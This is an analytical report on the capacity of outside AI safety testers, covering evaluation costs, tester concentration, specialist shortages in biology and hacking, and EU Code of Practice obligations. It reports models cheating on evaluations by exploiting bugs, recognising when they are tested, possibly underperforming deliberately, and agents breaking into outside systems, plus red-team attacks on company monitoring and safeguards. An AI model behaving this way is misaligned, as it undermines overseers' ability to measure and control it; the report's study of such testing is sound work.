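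In principle, METR could time each task once and use the result for many models, but models are outgrowing the tasks faster than before. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the longest tasks in a suite are eight times as long as the current horizon, models would reach them after three doublings, or 21 months at that pace. *METR Time Horizons* gives a more recent estimate of about tenfold growth a year, which would shorten this to about 11 months. Testers would then have roughly half as long to build a replacement suite with longer tasks.

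Longer tasks also take more computing, because each attempt generally uses more tokens and testers have to repeat the task. When a model succeeds half the time, ten attempts at a task measure its success rate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Halving the error to eight points takes 40 attempts. Deeper access can sometimes reduce the number of attempts needed. Charnock and colleagues point out that results can be less noisy when testers see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

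METR's expenditure horizon measures when an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person, which gives a rough sense of what long tests could cost. At the break-even point, one run on a 12-hour task costs as much as 12 hours of a person's work. Six runs on each of 30 such tasks would cost as much as 2,160 hours of work, more than a year's pay for one skilled worker. A model cheaper than a person would cost less to test.

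Cheating adds human labour because when a model may have exploited a bug, somebody has to check how it got its answer instead of relying on the grading program. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Discarding the suspect runs is quicker, but with Sol it would have left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, and those runs were probably among the most expensive. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a careful tester might repeat the test with different wording.

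AI can do some of the checking. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used automated review of the model's reasoning to detect cheating and look for deliberate underperformance. METR warned in its *Progress Report* (2025) that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. It had also found that AI-written code that passed automated tests rarely passed manual review.

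The extra work needed when a model can tell it is being tested is harder to budget for. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are learning to recognise evaluations, so testers have to work out how such a model would behave outside them. Repeating the same test would not answer that question if the model recognised it every time.

Costs can rise more slowly where a computer can check the work. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Some of the tasks would take a person weeks, but METR considers this kind of work cheap to verify. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it.

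However, tests that take little effort to grade may give a misleading picture. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with mechanical grading favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance than forecasts based on METR's chart. He credits METR with working on the problem, including in a newer benchmark report. METR found agents much weaker at challenges requiring strategic judgement or stealth. A program can't easily grade those skills, which matter a great deal if the worry is that an AI system could escape human control.

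### The load on the company's own staff

Someone inside the company has to set up each tester's access, protect the company's secrets and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff who know how to arrange secure access, and that the staff who do know may not have time. Longer testing windows add to the shortage because employees must oversee the testers for longer.

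For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI's staff answered METR's questionnaire, reviewed its text and supplied a set-up guide. A guide like that saves time when several testers need the same explanation, but OpenAI still has to review each tester's report.

The study at Anthropic took more specialised labour. METR believed the two employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration of AI research. Both met METR's team frequently and spent substantial time collecting data, analysing it and giving feedback. If each gave two days a week for 11 weeks, that alone would come to almost nine staff-weeks. Anthropic also had to make time for about 15 interviews and decide what to remove from the report before publication. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

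Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies adopt standard terms to shorten negotiations, and appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation. Both would help with administration, but a coordinator could not have replaced the two researchers at Anthropic. A second outside team asking the same questions that autumn would have needed the same two people.

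## Who does the testing, and how concentrated is it?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems. Far fewer test frontier models for severe dangers, and most of those specialise. Someone good at breaking into computer networks can't do a virologist's job, so the number of testers in each risk area is a better guide to capacity than the total.

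### Autonomy and deception

METR, the best-known tester of autonomy, is still small. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, which described it as the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading AI companies. METR's job advert *Operations Lead*, online in April 2025, mentioned a team of about 25. Business Insider later counted about 35, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In November 2026, METR's staff page named 25 technical and seven operations staff. With leaders and policy staff added, this is consistent with CNBC's (2026) figure of fewer than 50, taken from METR's website in October.

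METR's income has grown faster than its staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. In August 2026 it announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months, a figure confirmed in METR's *Updates*. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Still, $71 million would cover a year's pay for 141 people at $503,000, the highest salary Business Insider found in METR's job adverts. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent, not money.

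Apollo Research specialises in testing AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. *About Apollo* claims that Apollo ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025. Its job advert from late that year offered engineers the chance to run an evaluation campaign every couple of weeks. That would be about 26 campaigns a year, more than the 21 or so flagship releases of 2025.

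Apollo may not keep up that pace. By May 2026, evaluations had become its second priority, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026). Its first is now research into how scheming arises, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. It has also begun selling Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents. In January it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and raised money from investors. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. That may be right, but new staff could end up working on Watcher instead of evaluations.

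Apollo Research does not give a total headcount in these updates. It had three people in San Francisco in May and wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. In November, Apollo described a pilot with OpenAI that used six evaluators for four months.

Two other nonprofits, Redwood Research and Transluce, could add to the supply. Redwood studies how people might lose control of AI systems. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNBC lists Transluce with METR and Apollo among the small groups that Anthropic and OpenAI are now asking for help. Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

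### Biology, hacking and safeguards

SecureBio is the outside tester that OpenAI names most often for biology. It found that GPT-5.5 could help solve laboratory virology problems at an above-expert level, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Irregular and the British government's institute, UK AISI, do similar work on hacking, and UK AISI also tests safeguards.

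UK AISI has skilled people. Its specialists took six hours to find an attack that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify that the final version worked. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that it did. The institute also has access that other governments lack. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to American organisations, it made an exception for UK AISI. Central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried about being left out.

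By February 2025, the American institute, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute), had chosen the data company Scale AI as its first private evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities of their own. Scale had an obvious interest in making that argument. Even if a contractor runs the tests, the government still needs people who can judge whether they are any good.

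CAISI's leadership was also unsettled in 2026. In April, Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director and then reversed the decision while he was starting the job. The post was reportedly going to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Specialists may hesitate to join an agency that treats a new director this way, though the episode is little evidence of how many tests CAISI can run.

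Vals AI has grown proportionally much faster than METR. Its chief executive told CNBC that it had gone from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. But Vals builds benchmarks of how well models do the work of particular industries. Its growth helps companies choose a model but adds little to the supply of people who can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

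Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, may add more testers. Anthropic has announced that Faculty's employees will work inside Anthropic, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave in line with human values. Accenture is far larger than any of the nonprofits, so it could probably hire faster if the work pays. However, NPR points out that Accenture already helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Anthropic is paying Faculty directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government funds in the long run.

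### Two measures of concentration

Concentration is how much of the testing a few organisations do. The simplest measure is the share of all tests done by the four busiest testers, but it doesn't distinguish between four equal testers and one large tester with three small ones.

The sum of squared shares does. If the testers' shares of the work are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, the index is

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

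*H* equals 1 when one tester does all the testing and 1/*n* when *n* testers do equal shares. Dividing 1 by *H* therefore gives the number of equal-sized testers that would produce the same concentration.

The sample is ten releases from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Each entry means that a named organisation examined one release in one risk area, according to a system card, the tester's own report or press coverage. Five of the ten releases have a named hacking tester, including GPT-5.5, which UK AISI tested according to Transformer. METR's review of documents on Opus 4.6 also counts as an entry. Claude Fable 5.2 has no entries because its outside evaluators remain unnamed.

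That gives 23 entries from eight organisations. UK AISI has seven, METR five, SecureBio four and Irregular three. Andon Labs, Apollo Research, Gray Swan and Sequitur Research have one each. The top four account for 19 of the 23 entries, or 83%. The index is (49 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 529, or about 0.19, equivalent to about five testers of equal size.

Five testers may not sound alarming. But the picture changes when the entries are split by risk area:

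| Risk area | Testers and entries | Sum of squared shares | Releases examined | Releases examined without the busiest tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and autonomy | METR 5 | 1.00 | 5 | 0 |
| Biology | SecureBio 4, Sequitur 1 | 0.68 | 4 | 1 |
| Hacking | UK AISI 5, Irregular 3 | 0.53 | 5 | 3 |
| Safeguards | UK AISI 1, Gray Swan 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Deception and other behaviour | Apollo 1, Andon Labs 1, UK AISI 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 2 |
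| All areas | Eight testers, 23 entries | 0.19 | 9 | 9 |

No area has more than three named testers, so the top-four share is 100% in every area and can't be used to compare them. UK AISI was the busiest tester overall, but all nine releases would still have had some outside examination without it, whereas no named tester other than METR examined any of them for autonomy. Chemistry has no row because none of the named tests was specifically about it.

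A low index can also reflect a lack of testing. Deception appears to be the least concentrated area only because three organisations each examined one release. They looked at different things, and none could have replaced another at short notice.

The overall figures don't depend much on how one counts. Counting each tester only once per release lowers the index to 0.18. Apollo runs campaigns so often that the sample probably misses much of its work. If Apollo had tested all ten releases, it would be the busiest tester, but the top four would still have 81% of the entries and the index would be 0.20.

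The figures for single risk areas are less reliable, since one unreported test could change them a lot. The sample also gives a document review the same weight as weeks of testing, and leaves out METR's assessments of whole companies and the government institutes' continuing work. It doesn't cover Google, Meta or xAI.

The entries also differ between the two developers. All the entries for SecureBio and Irregular are for OpenAI's models, and four of METR's five are for Anthropic's. None of Anthropic's six releases has a named outside tester for biological dangers. Much of the difference is probably due to disclosure, since OpenAI names more of its testers than Anthropic does.

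### Gaps, shared mistakes and dependence

A tester could leave a gap without closing, either because its research priorities change, as Apollo's have, or because an emergency takes up its staff's time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a contractor worked on the outside investigation, according to CNBC. Two people are about a twelfth of the technical staff listed on METR's November page. The investigation was surely worth doing, but it drew on the same small group that tests new models, and there will probably be more incidents.

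When several developers use one tester, its mistakes can also affect them all, for example if it reuses a faulty test environment. In 2026, models from Meta and Google each reached outside companies during tests run with the same contractor, Irregular, though this doesn't prove that the incidents had the same cause or that Irregular was to blame. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

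Faulty methods are harder to notice than escapes. If the only tester in an area scores its tasks badly, its results for different companies will be consistent but wrong. SecureBio was the only named biology tester for three of the four OpenAI models in the sample, so a disagreement like the one between SecureBio and Sequitur over GPT-6.2 Astra could not have emerged for those three.

Some of the eight organisations are also less separate than the index implies. UK AISI is both a partner of METR and one of its donors. In one report, METR disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks such ties are hard to avoid because people with the right expertise will have met during their careers.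 He is probably right, but this means a second opinion may come from someone with the same training and friends as the person who gave the first.

Testers also depend on a small number of developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable audit. Freedman worries that evaluators who rely on the large AI companies for revenue will start approving whatever they are shown.

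Refusing payment, as METR does, helps but doesn't remove the problem. METR even turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it acknowledges that its access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

SecureBio's experience suggests that outside testers have little bargaining power, even though they are scarce. It had already reduced the scope of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra and agreed with OpenAI on five business days for testing, but it received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". His explanation is plausible, though he has an interest here because he sits on Apollo's board. A shortage of testers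 raises their bargaining power only if a developer needs one before it can release a model.

Testers also benefit from contacts inside a company, which the company can cut off. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, testers who rely on employees to explain what a model does would learn less, even with the same formal access.

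### The case for a few strong testers

The most obvious argument for concentration is that testers get better with practice. METR published its attack on Anthropic's monitoring nearly seven months before the one on OpenAI's. A new organisation would have had to learn what METR's staff already knew from the first attempt.

Results are also easier to compare when the same people test several companies. If five testers each used their own methods on a different developer, a reader could not tell whether a lower score meant a safer model or a weaker test. Scale AI made a related argument for its arrangement with the US institute, which would let a developer take one set of tests and choose to share the results with government institutes around the world.

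Security is perhaps a stronger argument. Every organisation that holds details of an unreleased model, or working instructions for defeating its safeguards, is another target for thieves. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and they later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR had security consultants, which a smaller tester might not have had, and both METR and the consultants believe that nobody obtained sensitive information.

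Having more testers could also make it easier for a developer to find a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between testers and developers. Without such rules, twenty weak testers competing for OpenAI's business might be worse than three strong ones. Financial auditing also relies on a few very large firms, so a concentrated market can at least function.

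These are good arguments against having dozens of testers in each area, but weaker arguments for having only one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each tester has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger and a 5% chance of leaking something important, and that the chances are independent.

| Testers in one risk area | Chance that all miss the danger | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
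| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Adding a second tester cuts the chance of a miss by 16 percentage points and raises the chance of a leak by about five. Adding a third cuts the chance of a miss by only about three points and raises the chance of a leak by almost the same amount as the second did. If a leak and a miss are equally bad, two testers are better than one or three.

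The value of a second tester depends largely on its independence from the first. Two testers with the same tasks and habits would tend to miss the same dangers, so the second would add risk for little benefit. A second tester is most useful if it designs its own tests, but this is also the slowest and most expensive way to become a tester.

Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia where no single organisation has all the necessary expertise. A consortium could, for example, combine SecureBio's biologists with UK AISI's specialists in breaking safeguards. But a consortium of existing testers would not provide a second opinion on autonomy, where METR is the only tester in the sample. For that, Redwood, Apollo or a government institute would have to take on work that METR now does, using staff they presumably already need for other work.

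## Why are testers who know both machine learning and biology or hacking so scarce?

New testing organisations would need people who understand both how models behave and the danger they are testing for. A virologist can recognise a laboratory method that would fail, but may not know how to get a model's best answer. A machine-learning engineer usually knows how to get that answer but can't judge whether the method would work. Few people have both skills, but organisations can often pair two specialists instead, and mostly recruit that way. It is harder to find specialists who know enough about the other field to work with a colleague from it, will accept the pay, and can pass security vetting if the employer is a government.

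### What biologists do in an evaluation

Biologists judge whether a model's advice would work. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a job advert with a 6 September 2026 deadline, describes this as telling scientifically meaningful answers from plausible-sounding ones. The difference is easy to miss. In a laboratory trial published in February 2026, AI models often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one task. Novices with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the right materials about as often. An engineer reading the same advice would probably have thought the list of materials was complete and well organised.

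Biologists also write test questions. A good question needs an answer that a model couldn't have memorised, so it often draws on what people learn at the bench, such as why an experiment failed. According to METR (2026), one benchmark of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test, cost an estimated $0.4 million, and another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million. Brundage and colleagues point out that in biosecurity the questions and answer keys may be too sensitive to publish widely. A tester therefore can't just pay strangers online to write them.

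The third job, running laboratory trials, takes the most labour.

### A year's work for one laboratory result

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

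Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it.

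Running the trial fairly took many people besides the scientists. Graders were not supposed to know which group a participant belonged to, so two coordinators collected and mixed the samples before grading.

| Work | People | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Designing, piloting and running the trial | Core team of 4 | More than a year each, or roughly 200 staff-weeks |
| Attempting the tasks | 153 paid novices | About 22,600 hours in the laboratory |
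| Collecting and mixing samples | 2 coordinators | Hours not public |
| Assigning participants to groups | 1 independent statistician | Hours not public |
| Deciding who had attended enough for a secondary analysis | 3 independent adjudicators | Hours not public |
| Advising on design and on the risks of publishing | 10 board members | Hours not public |

The core team's 200 staff-weeks are almost 70 times what METR's employee spent attacking Anthropic's monitoring. Some of that time went on decisions that only experienced biologists could make. The warm-up task tested how accurately participants could measure tiny amounts of liquid, and so few passed that the team added an easier threshold for moving on after the first day. After the trial, but before learning who had used AI, the team cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original target. Participants had received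 only small volumes of the DNA they needed, so the team based the new target on what its own staff could achieve.

Even with all this work, the trial could not measure a moderate effect precisely. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it leaves open whether AI gave novices no help or a useful amount.

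The trial cost $1.9 million, but a METR researcher who helped run it thinks the main barrier to more such trials is talent, "especially excellent ops" (operations, the practical running of a study), rather than cost. The scarce person may therefore be someone who can recruit 153 novices, get ethical approval, keep the laboratory supplied and prevent graders from learning who was in which group, rather than a virologist or machine-learning engineer. Active Site, the nonprofit behind the trial, was hiring both scientists and operators when it published *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

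METR proposes running trials of this kind perhaps twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each model. If each trial still took four people a full year, two a year would occupy eight people full time. A team with experience should be faster, but some of the next trials will be harder. To find out whether AI helps experts design new weapons, researchers would have to recruit teams of experts as participants, and testers want to hire many of the same people.

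### What hacking specialists do

Much of the work in testing a model's hacking ability is building something for it to attack. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers with flaws that an attacker could combine to get from one machine to the next. The builder has to make the route realistic and automate the set-up so that every attempt starts from the same network. A mistake can change what the test measures, as a set-up error did when UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

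Specialists also judge whether an exploit (a way of using a software flaw to take control of a program) is real. A model may describe a convincing attack that doesn't work, or one that works only because the test machine lacks the usual defences, so somebody has to try it on a clean machine with those defences on.

The third task is working out what the model did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber team lists checking unusual behaviour, such as cheating in evaluations, as part of the daily work. The institute has allowed a model up to 100 million tokens for one hacking attempt. Much of that may be the model rereading earlier text, but if only 1% is new and worth a person's attention, that is still about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Twelve attempts would take 600 hours, or 15 staff-weeks. Testers therefore have to use software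 to pick out the important passages, and then a specialist has to decide whether the model found a clever attack or exploited a mistake in the test.

Formal training is less of a barrier in hacking than in biology. In one advert for its cyber team, the AI Security Institute gave examples of suitable backgrounds. One was a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems) with at least a year's experience, who has built hacking challenges or ranges, knows the programming language Python well, and is interested in AI safety. Another was an engineer from a company that trains people in hacking. Such people are not common, but a good one could be ready in a few years. For the virologist's post, the institute wants a doctorate or equivalent experience, as well as experience of judging how new technologies could help someone misuse biology.

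Recruits also have to stay long enough to be useful. In a similar cyber advert on JobLeads, the institute asked applicants to commit to at least 24 months.

### Vetting, pay and competing employers

Security vetting narrows the choice further. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its chemical and biological team makes every appointment conditional on Developed Vetting, a British government clearance. Applicants must have lived in the UK for at least five of the past ten years. The advert for a virologist gave a stricter guide of around ten years. The institute will sponsor people without clearance, but it can't quickly hire a virologist who has just arrived from Germany or Brazil. The cyber team's notice mentions higher clearance only for some roles. A nonprofit can hire more freely, but its staff may lack access to classified knowledge about weapons.

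AI companies compete for the same people and usually offer higher pay. Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) and *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* (2025) both advertise jobs building safety systems inside the company. Anthropic also pays trainees on its fellowship programme, where possible mentors include the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Among the employers that usually pay less, the Alan Turing Institute advertised a post in its Offensive Security Unit, part of a British government programme on AI security research.

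| Post | Date | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: combined researcher and engineer, biology and chemistry | July 2025 | $280,000 to $340,000 |
| Anthropic: biological safety scientist | April 2026 | $300,000 to $320,000 |
| Anthropic: fellow in London | Cohorts starting May and July 2026 | £2,310 a week |
| AI Security Institute: virologist | September 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| AI Security Institute: cyber team | November 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
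| Alan Turing Institute: offensive security | June 2026 | £45,505 to £51,465 |

At an assumed $1.35 to the pound, UK AISI's top salary is about $196,000, roughly two-thirds of the $300,000 at the bottom of Anthropic's range for a biological safety scientist. Part of the gap reflects the difference between London and San Francisco, and UK AISI adds a pension contribution worth about £22,000 a year at the top grade. But even within London, a young researcher could earn more as a trainee at Anthropic than as a fairly senior tester in government. The Anthropic fellow's stipend would come to about £120,000 over a full year, which is more than UK AISI offers at the third of its five grades. The fellowship is temporary, but it also provides around $15,000 a month for computing.

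UK AISI has already loosened the usual pay rules by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. At its top grade, the allowance makes up almost half of the salary. METR, a nonprofit, has offered up to $503,000, so low pay cannot explain every unfilled job.

People who join a developer tend to stay. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports research by the investment firm SignalFire on employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. Two years later, Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. These figures cover all kinds of staff, and the number of testers who have left for developers isn't public. But the figures suggest that a specialist hired by a developer will often be unavailable to outside testers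 for years, and may then move to another developer.

Several projects rely on the same few specialists outside the companies. Hong and colleagues thank four people at SecureBio for helping with their trial, and one of them, Jasper Götting, was also an adjudicator. Three of those four also co-wrote a second biology study published that month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models before release, and Reuters reported in October that it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If a few people left SecureBio, that could delay several of the main sources of evidence about AI and biology at once.

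### How good is the evidence of a shortage?

Employers who say they can't find enough skilled people often may mean that they can't find them at the salary they want to pay. If the Alan Turing Institute struggled to hire an expert hacker for £51,000, that would be weak evidence that expert hackers are scarce. METR's complaint that it lacks talent is more convincing because its pay is so high, but it may be turning down people whom another organisation would train.

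Surveys of the whole cybersecurity profession are a poor measure of the shortage of testers who know both machine learning and hacking. They often count the extra people managers say they need, which can include posts that nobody has the money to fill. Some of the organizations that run these surveys also sell training and certificates, so they benefit from a large estimate. Most people in cybersecurity defend ordinary company networks, and knowing that banks lack staff to watch for intruders doesn't help us estimate how many people can build a realistic simulated network for testing an AI agent.

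Job adverts are more direct evidence, but they show demand better than scarcity. The AI Security Institute had no open technical roles on its careers page in March 2026, which suggests that it is sometimes limited by the number of posts it can offer. By September it was looking for the virologist, a scientist to work on biological models, and someone to attack model safeguards, according to its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* and *Misuse Red Team* adverts. These adverts show that the institute wants to grow, but not how many good people applied or how long the jobs stayed empty.

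The same caution applies to Anthropic, which advertised for a biological safety scientist in April and was advertising the same job title in July, at $300,000. It may have failed to fill the post, or filled it and wanted another person.

Pay is better evidence, at least for biology. The website that carried the July advert put the median for research scientists at $216,750, based on 122 advertised salaries, and Anthropic was offering 38% more. Anthropic may pay everyone more than other employers do, but biologists with doctorates rarely earn that much in universities, so the company evidently thinks people who can do this job are hard to get.

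The evidence for a shortage is stronger in biology than in hacking. Biology testers need longer training and, at UK AISI, stricter vetting, and the same names keep appearing on different studies. In hacking, UK AISI will consider people with a year's experience, and higher pay might attract many more of them. The shortage in hacking is probably worst among senior people who can design a new range or recognise an unfamiliar attack.

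### Hiring two people instead of one

Most testers don't require one person to have both skills. UK AISI tells applicants for a virologist post that they "do not need to be a machine learning researcher", though they must understand AI well enough to discuss the design of an evaluation. The team hires its programmers separately, through adverts such as *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*. UK AISI's *Cyber Security researcher* advert similarly describes a team of security researchers, machine-learning researchers and engineers, though the institute would also consider a generalist who covers several of these areas.

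Other employers recruit in the same way. Effective Altruism's jobs board listed separate posts at the testing company 10a Labs for a machine-learning engineer and for someone to red-team AI models on hacking. OpenAI advertised for a biosafety specialist to run red-teaming and wanted someone able to work with engineers, but it listed experience of AI evaluations only as "nice to have". The exception among these adverts is Anthropic's, for a combined researcher and engineer.

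Dropping the requirement that testers have both skills can greatly increase the number of candidates. The figures below are invented and assume that meeting one condition doesn't make a person more or less likely to meet another.

| Condition | Share who meet it | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist with a suitable doctorate | – | 2,000 |
| Has experience of assessing biosecurity risks | 20% | 400 |
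| Can pass the vetting | 50% | 200 |
| Would accept the pay and location | 25% | 50 |
| Can also do machine-learning research | 10% | 5 |

An employer that wants both skills in one person has five candidates in the whole country. Pairing a virologist with an engineer raises that to 50, but the table shows that pairing alone doesn't solve the problem. Raising the pay so that half of the vetted specialists would accept, instead of a quarter, would also double the number of candidates.

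Pairing an engineer with a virologist can slow testing. Suppose a developer gives a tester five days with a model. An engineer who also knows biology can run a set of questions each day, judge the answers that evening and write better questions for the next morning, which gives five rounds. If the engineer has to wait a day for a virologist who is busy with other evaluations, there is time for only three rounds, on the first, third and fifth days, and nobody has judged the last set when access ends. To avoid this delay, the virologist has to be free during the testing window, so sharing one virologist among several teams saves less labour than it seems to.

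Some mistakes also take knowledge of both fields to diagnose. When a model gives a poor answer about growing cells, the biologist may conclude that it doesn't know the subject, while the engineer may suspect a bad prompt. They have to test both explanations. The laboratory trial had a similar problem. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although a photograph of sick cells might have helped a model find what was wrong. But those who uploaded more images did no better at the cell-growing task, so the researchers could not tell how much using the models badly had held the novices back.

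Pairing two specialists causes more problems when they work for different organisations. Brundage and colleagues warn that such teams can blur accountability for the result, produce work of uneven quality, and have trouble managing conflicts of interest. If a virologist from one organisation approves the questions and an engineer from another runs them, either can assume that the other has checked whether the test measures the right thing. Putting one person in charge of the final judgement helps, but that person needs some understanding of both fields. A testing organisation therefore probably still needs one or two people with both skills, even if most of its staff have only one.

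Brundage and colleagues see universities as a large pool of people with many of the necessary technical skills, including graduate students who could use the extra income. This could help more with pairing specialists from each field than with finding people who know both, because a virology student could start by checking answers under supervision while learning how evaluations work. But supervision would take time from specialists who are already scarce, so hiring ten students at once might temporarily reduce a small team's output.

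### Whether AI is reducing the need for specialists

AI can now supply much biological knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI did better on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity than novices who had only the internet, and better than experts. In the laboratory trial, published the same month, AI did not significantly change how many novices completed the core tasks. The two results are compatible if AI is better at answering questions than at teaching people to work with their hands. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what the work should look like. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and today's models may be more useful in a laboratory.

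For testers, this suggests that AI could take over some of the specialist's desk work, such as drafting questions, marking answers against a guide and finding suspicious passages in long records. It could also help an engineer learn enough biology to work better with a virologist. But someone still has to catch the errors. In its essay on the trial, METR asks how researchers could find the models' wrong advice in hundreds of pages. A second model could help with the search, but if it has the same knowledge gaps as the first, it may accept the same wrong DNA sequence.

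Better models also create more work for specialists. As long as models did worse than biologists on written tests, a developer could cite a low score as evidence that the danger was small. That argument stopped working in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR's essay argues that written tests are no longer enough, so testers now need laboratory trials, which take far more labour. Written questions have also become harder to produce, because one that challenges the best model will often be too hard for most virologists to answer or mark.

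Employers don't yet seem to be replacing specialists with AI. In September, UK AISI advertised for a virologist to help its chemical and biological team, which it expected to "hugely scale" the range and complexity of its evaluations over the next year. Experience of using AI to speed up research was an advantage, but UK AISI still wanted a doctorate or its equivalent. AI may be saving time on each evaluation, but not enough to offset the growing number and difficulty of evaluations.

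## How much testing does the EU Code of Practice require?

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models before release. A company is exempt if its model is about as safe as another that has already gone through a risk assessment, or if it searches for an evaluator and fails to appoint one. Because of the second exemption, the Code requires less outside testing when testers are scarce.

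The rules come from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter covers models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act requires developers to evaluate these models and reduce the risks, and the Code is a voluntary way to show that they do. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list, so they have to find another way to show that they comply with the Act.

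### What a company must arrange

A company has to assess each risk separately, and four are compulsory:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of human control over a model
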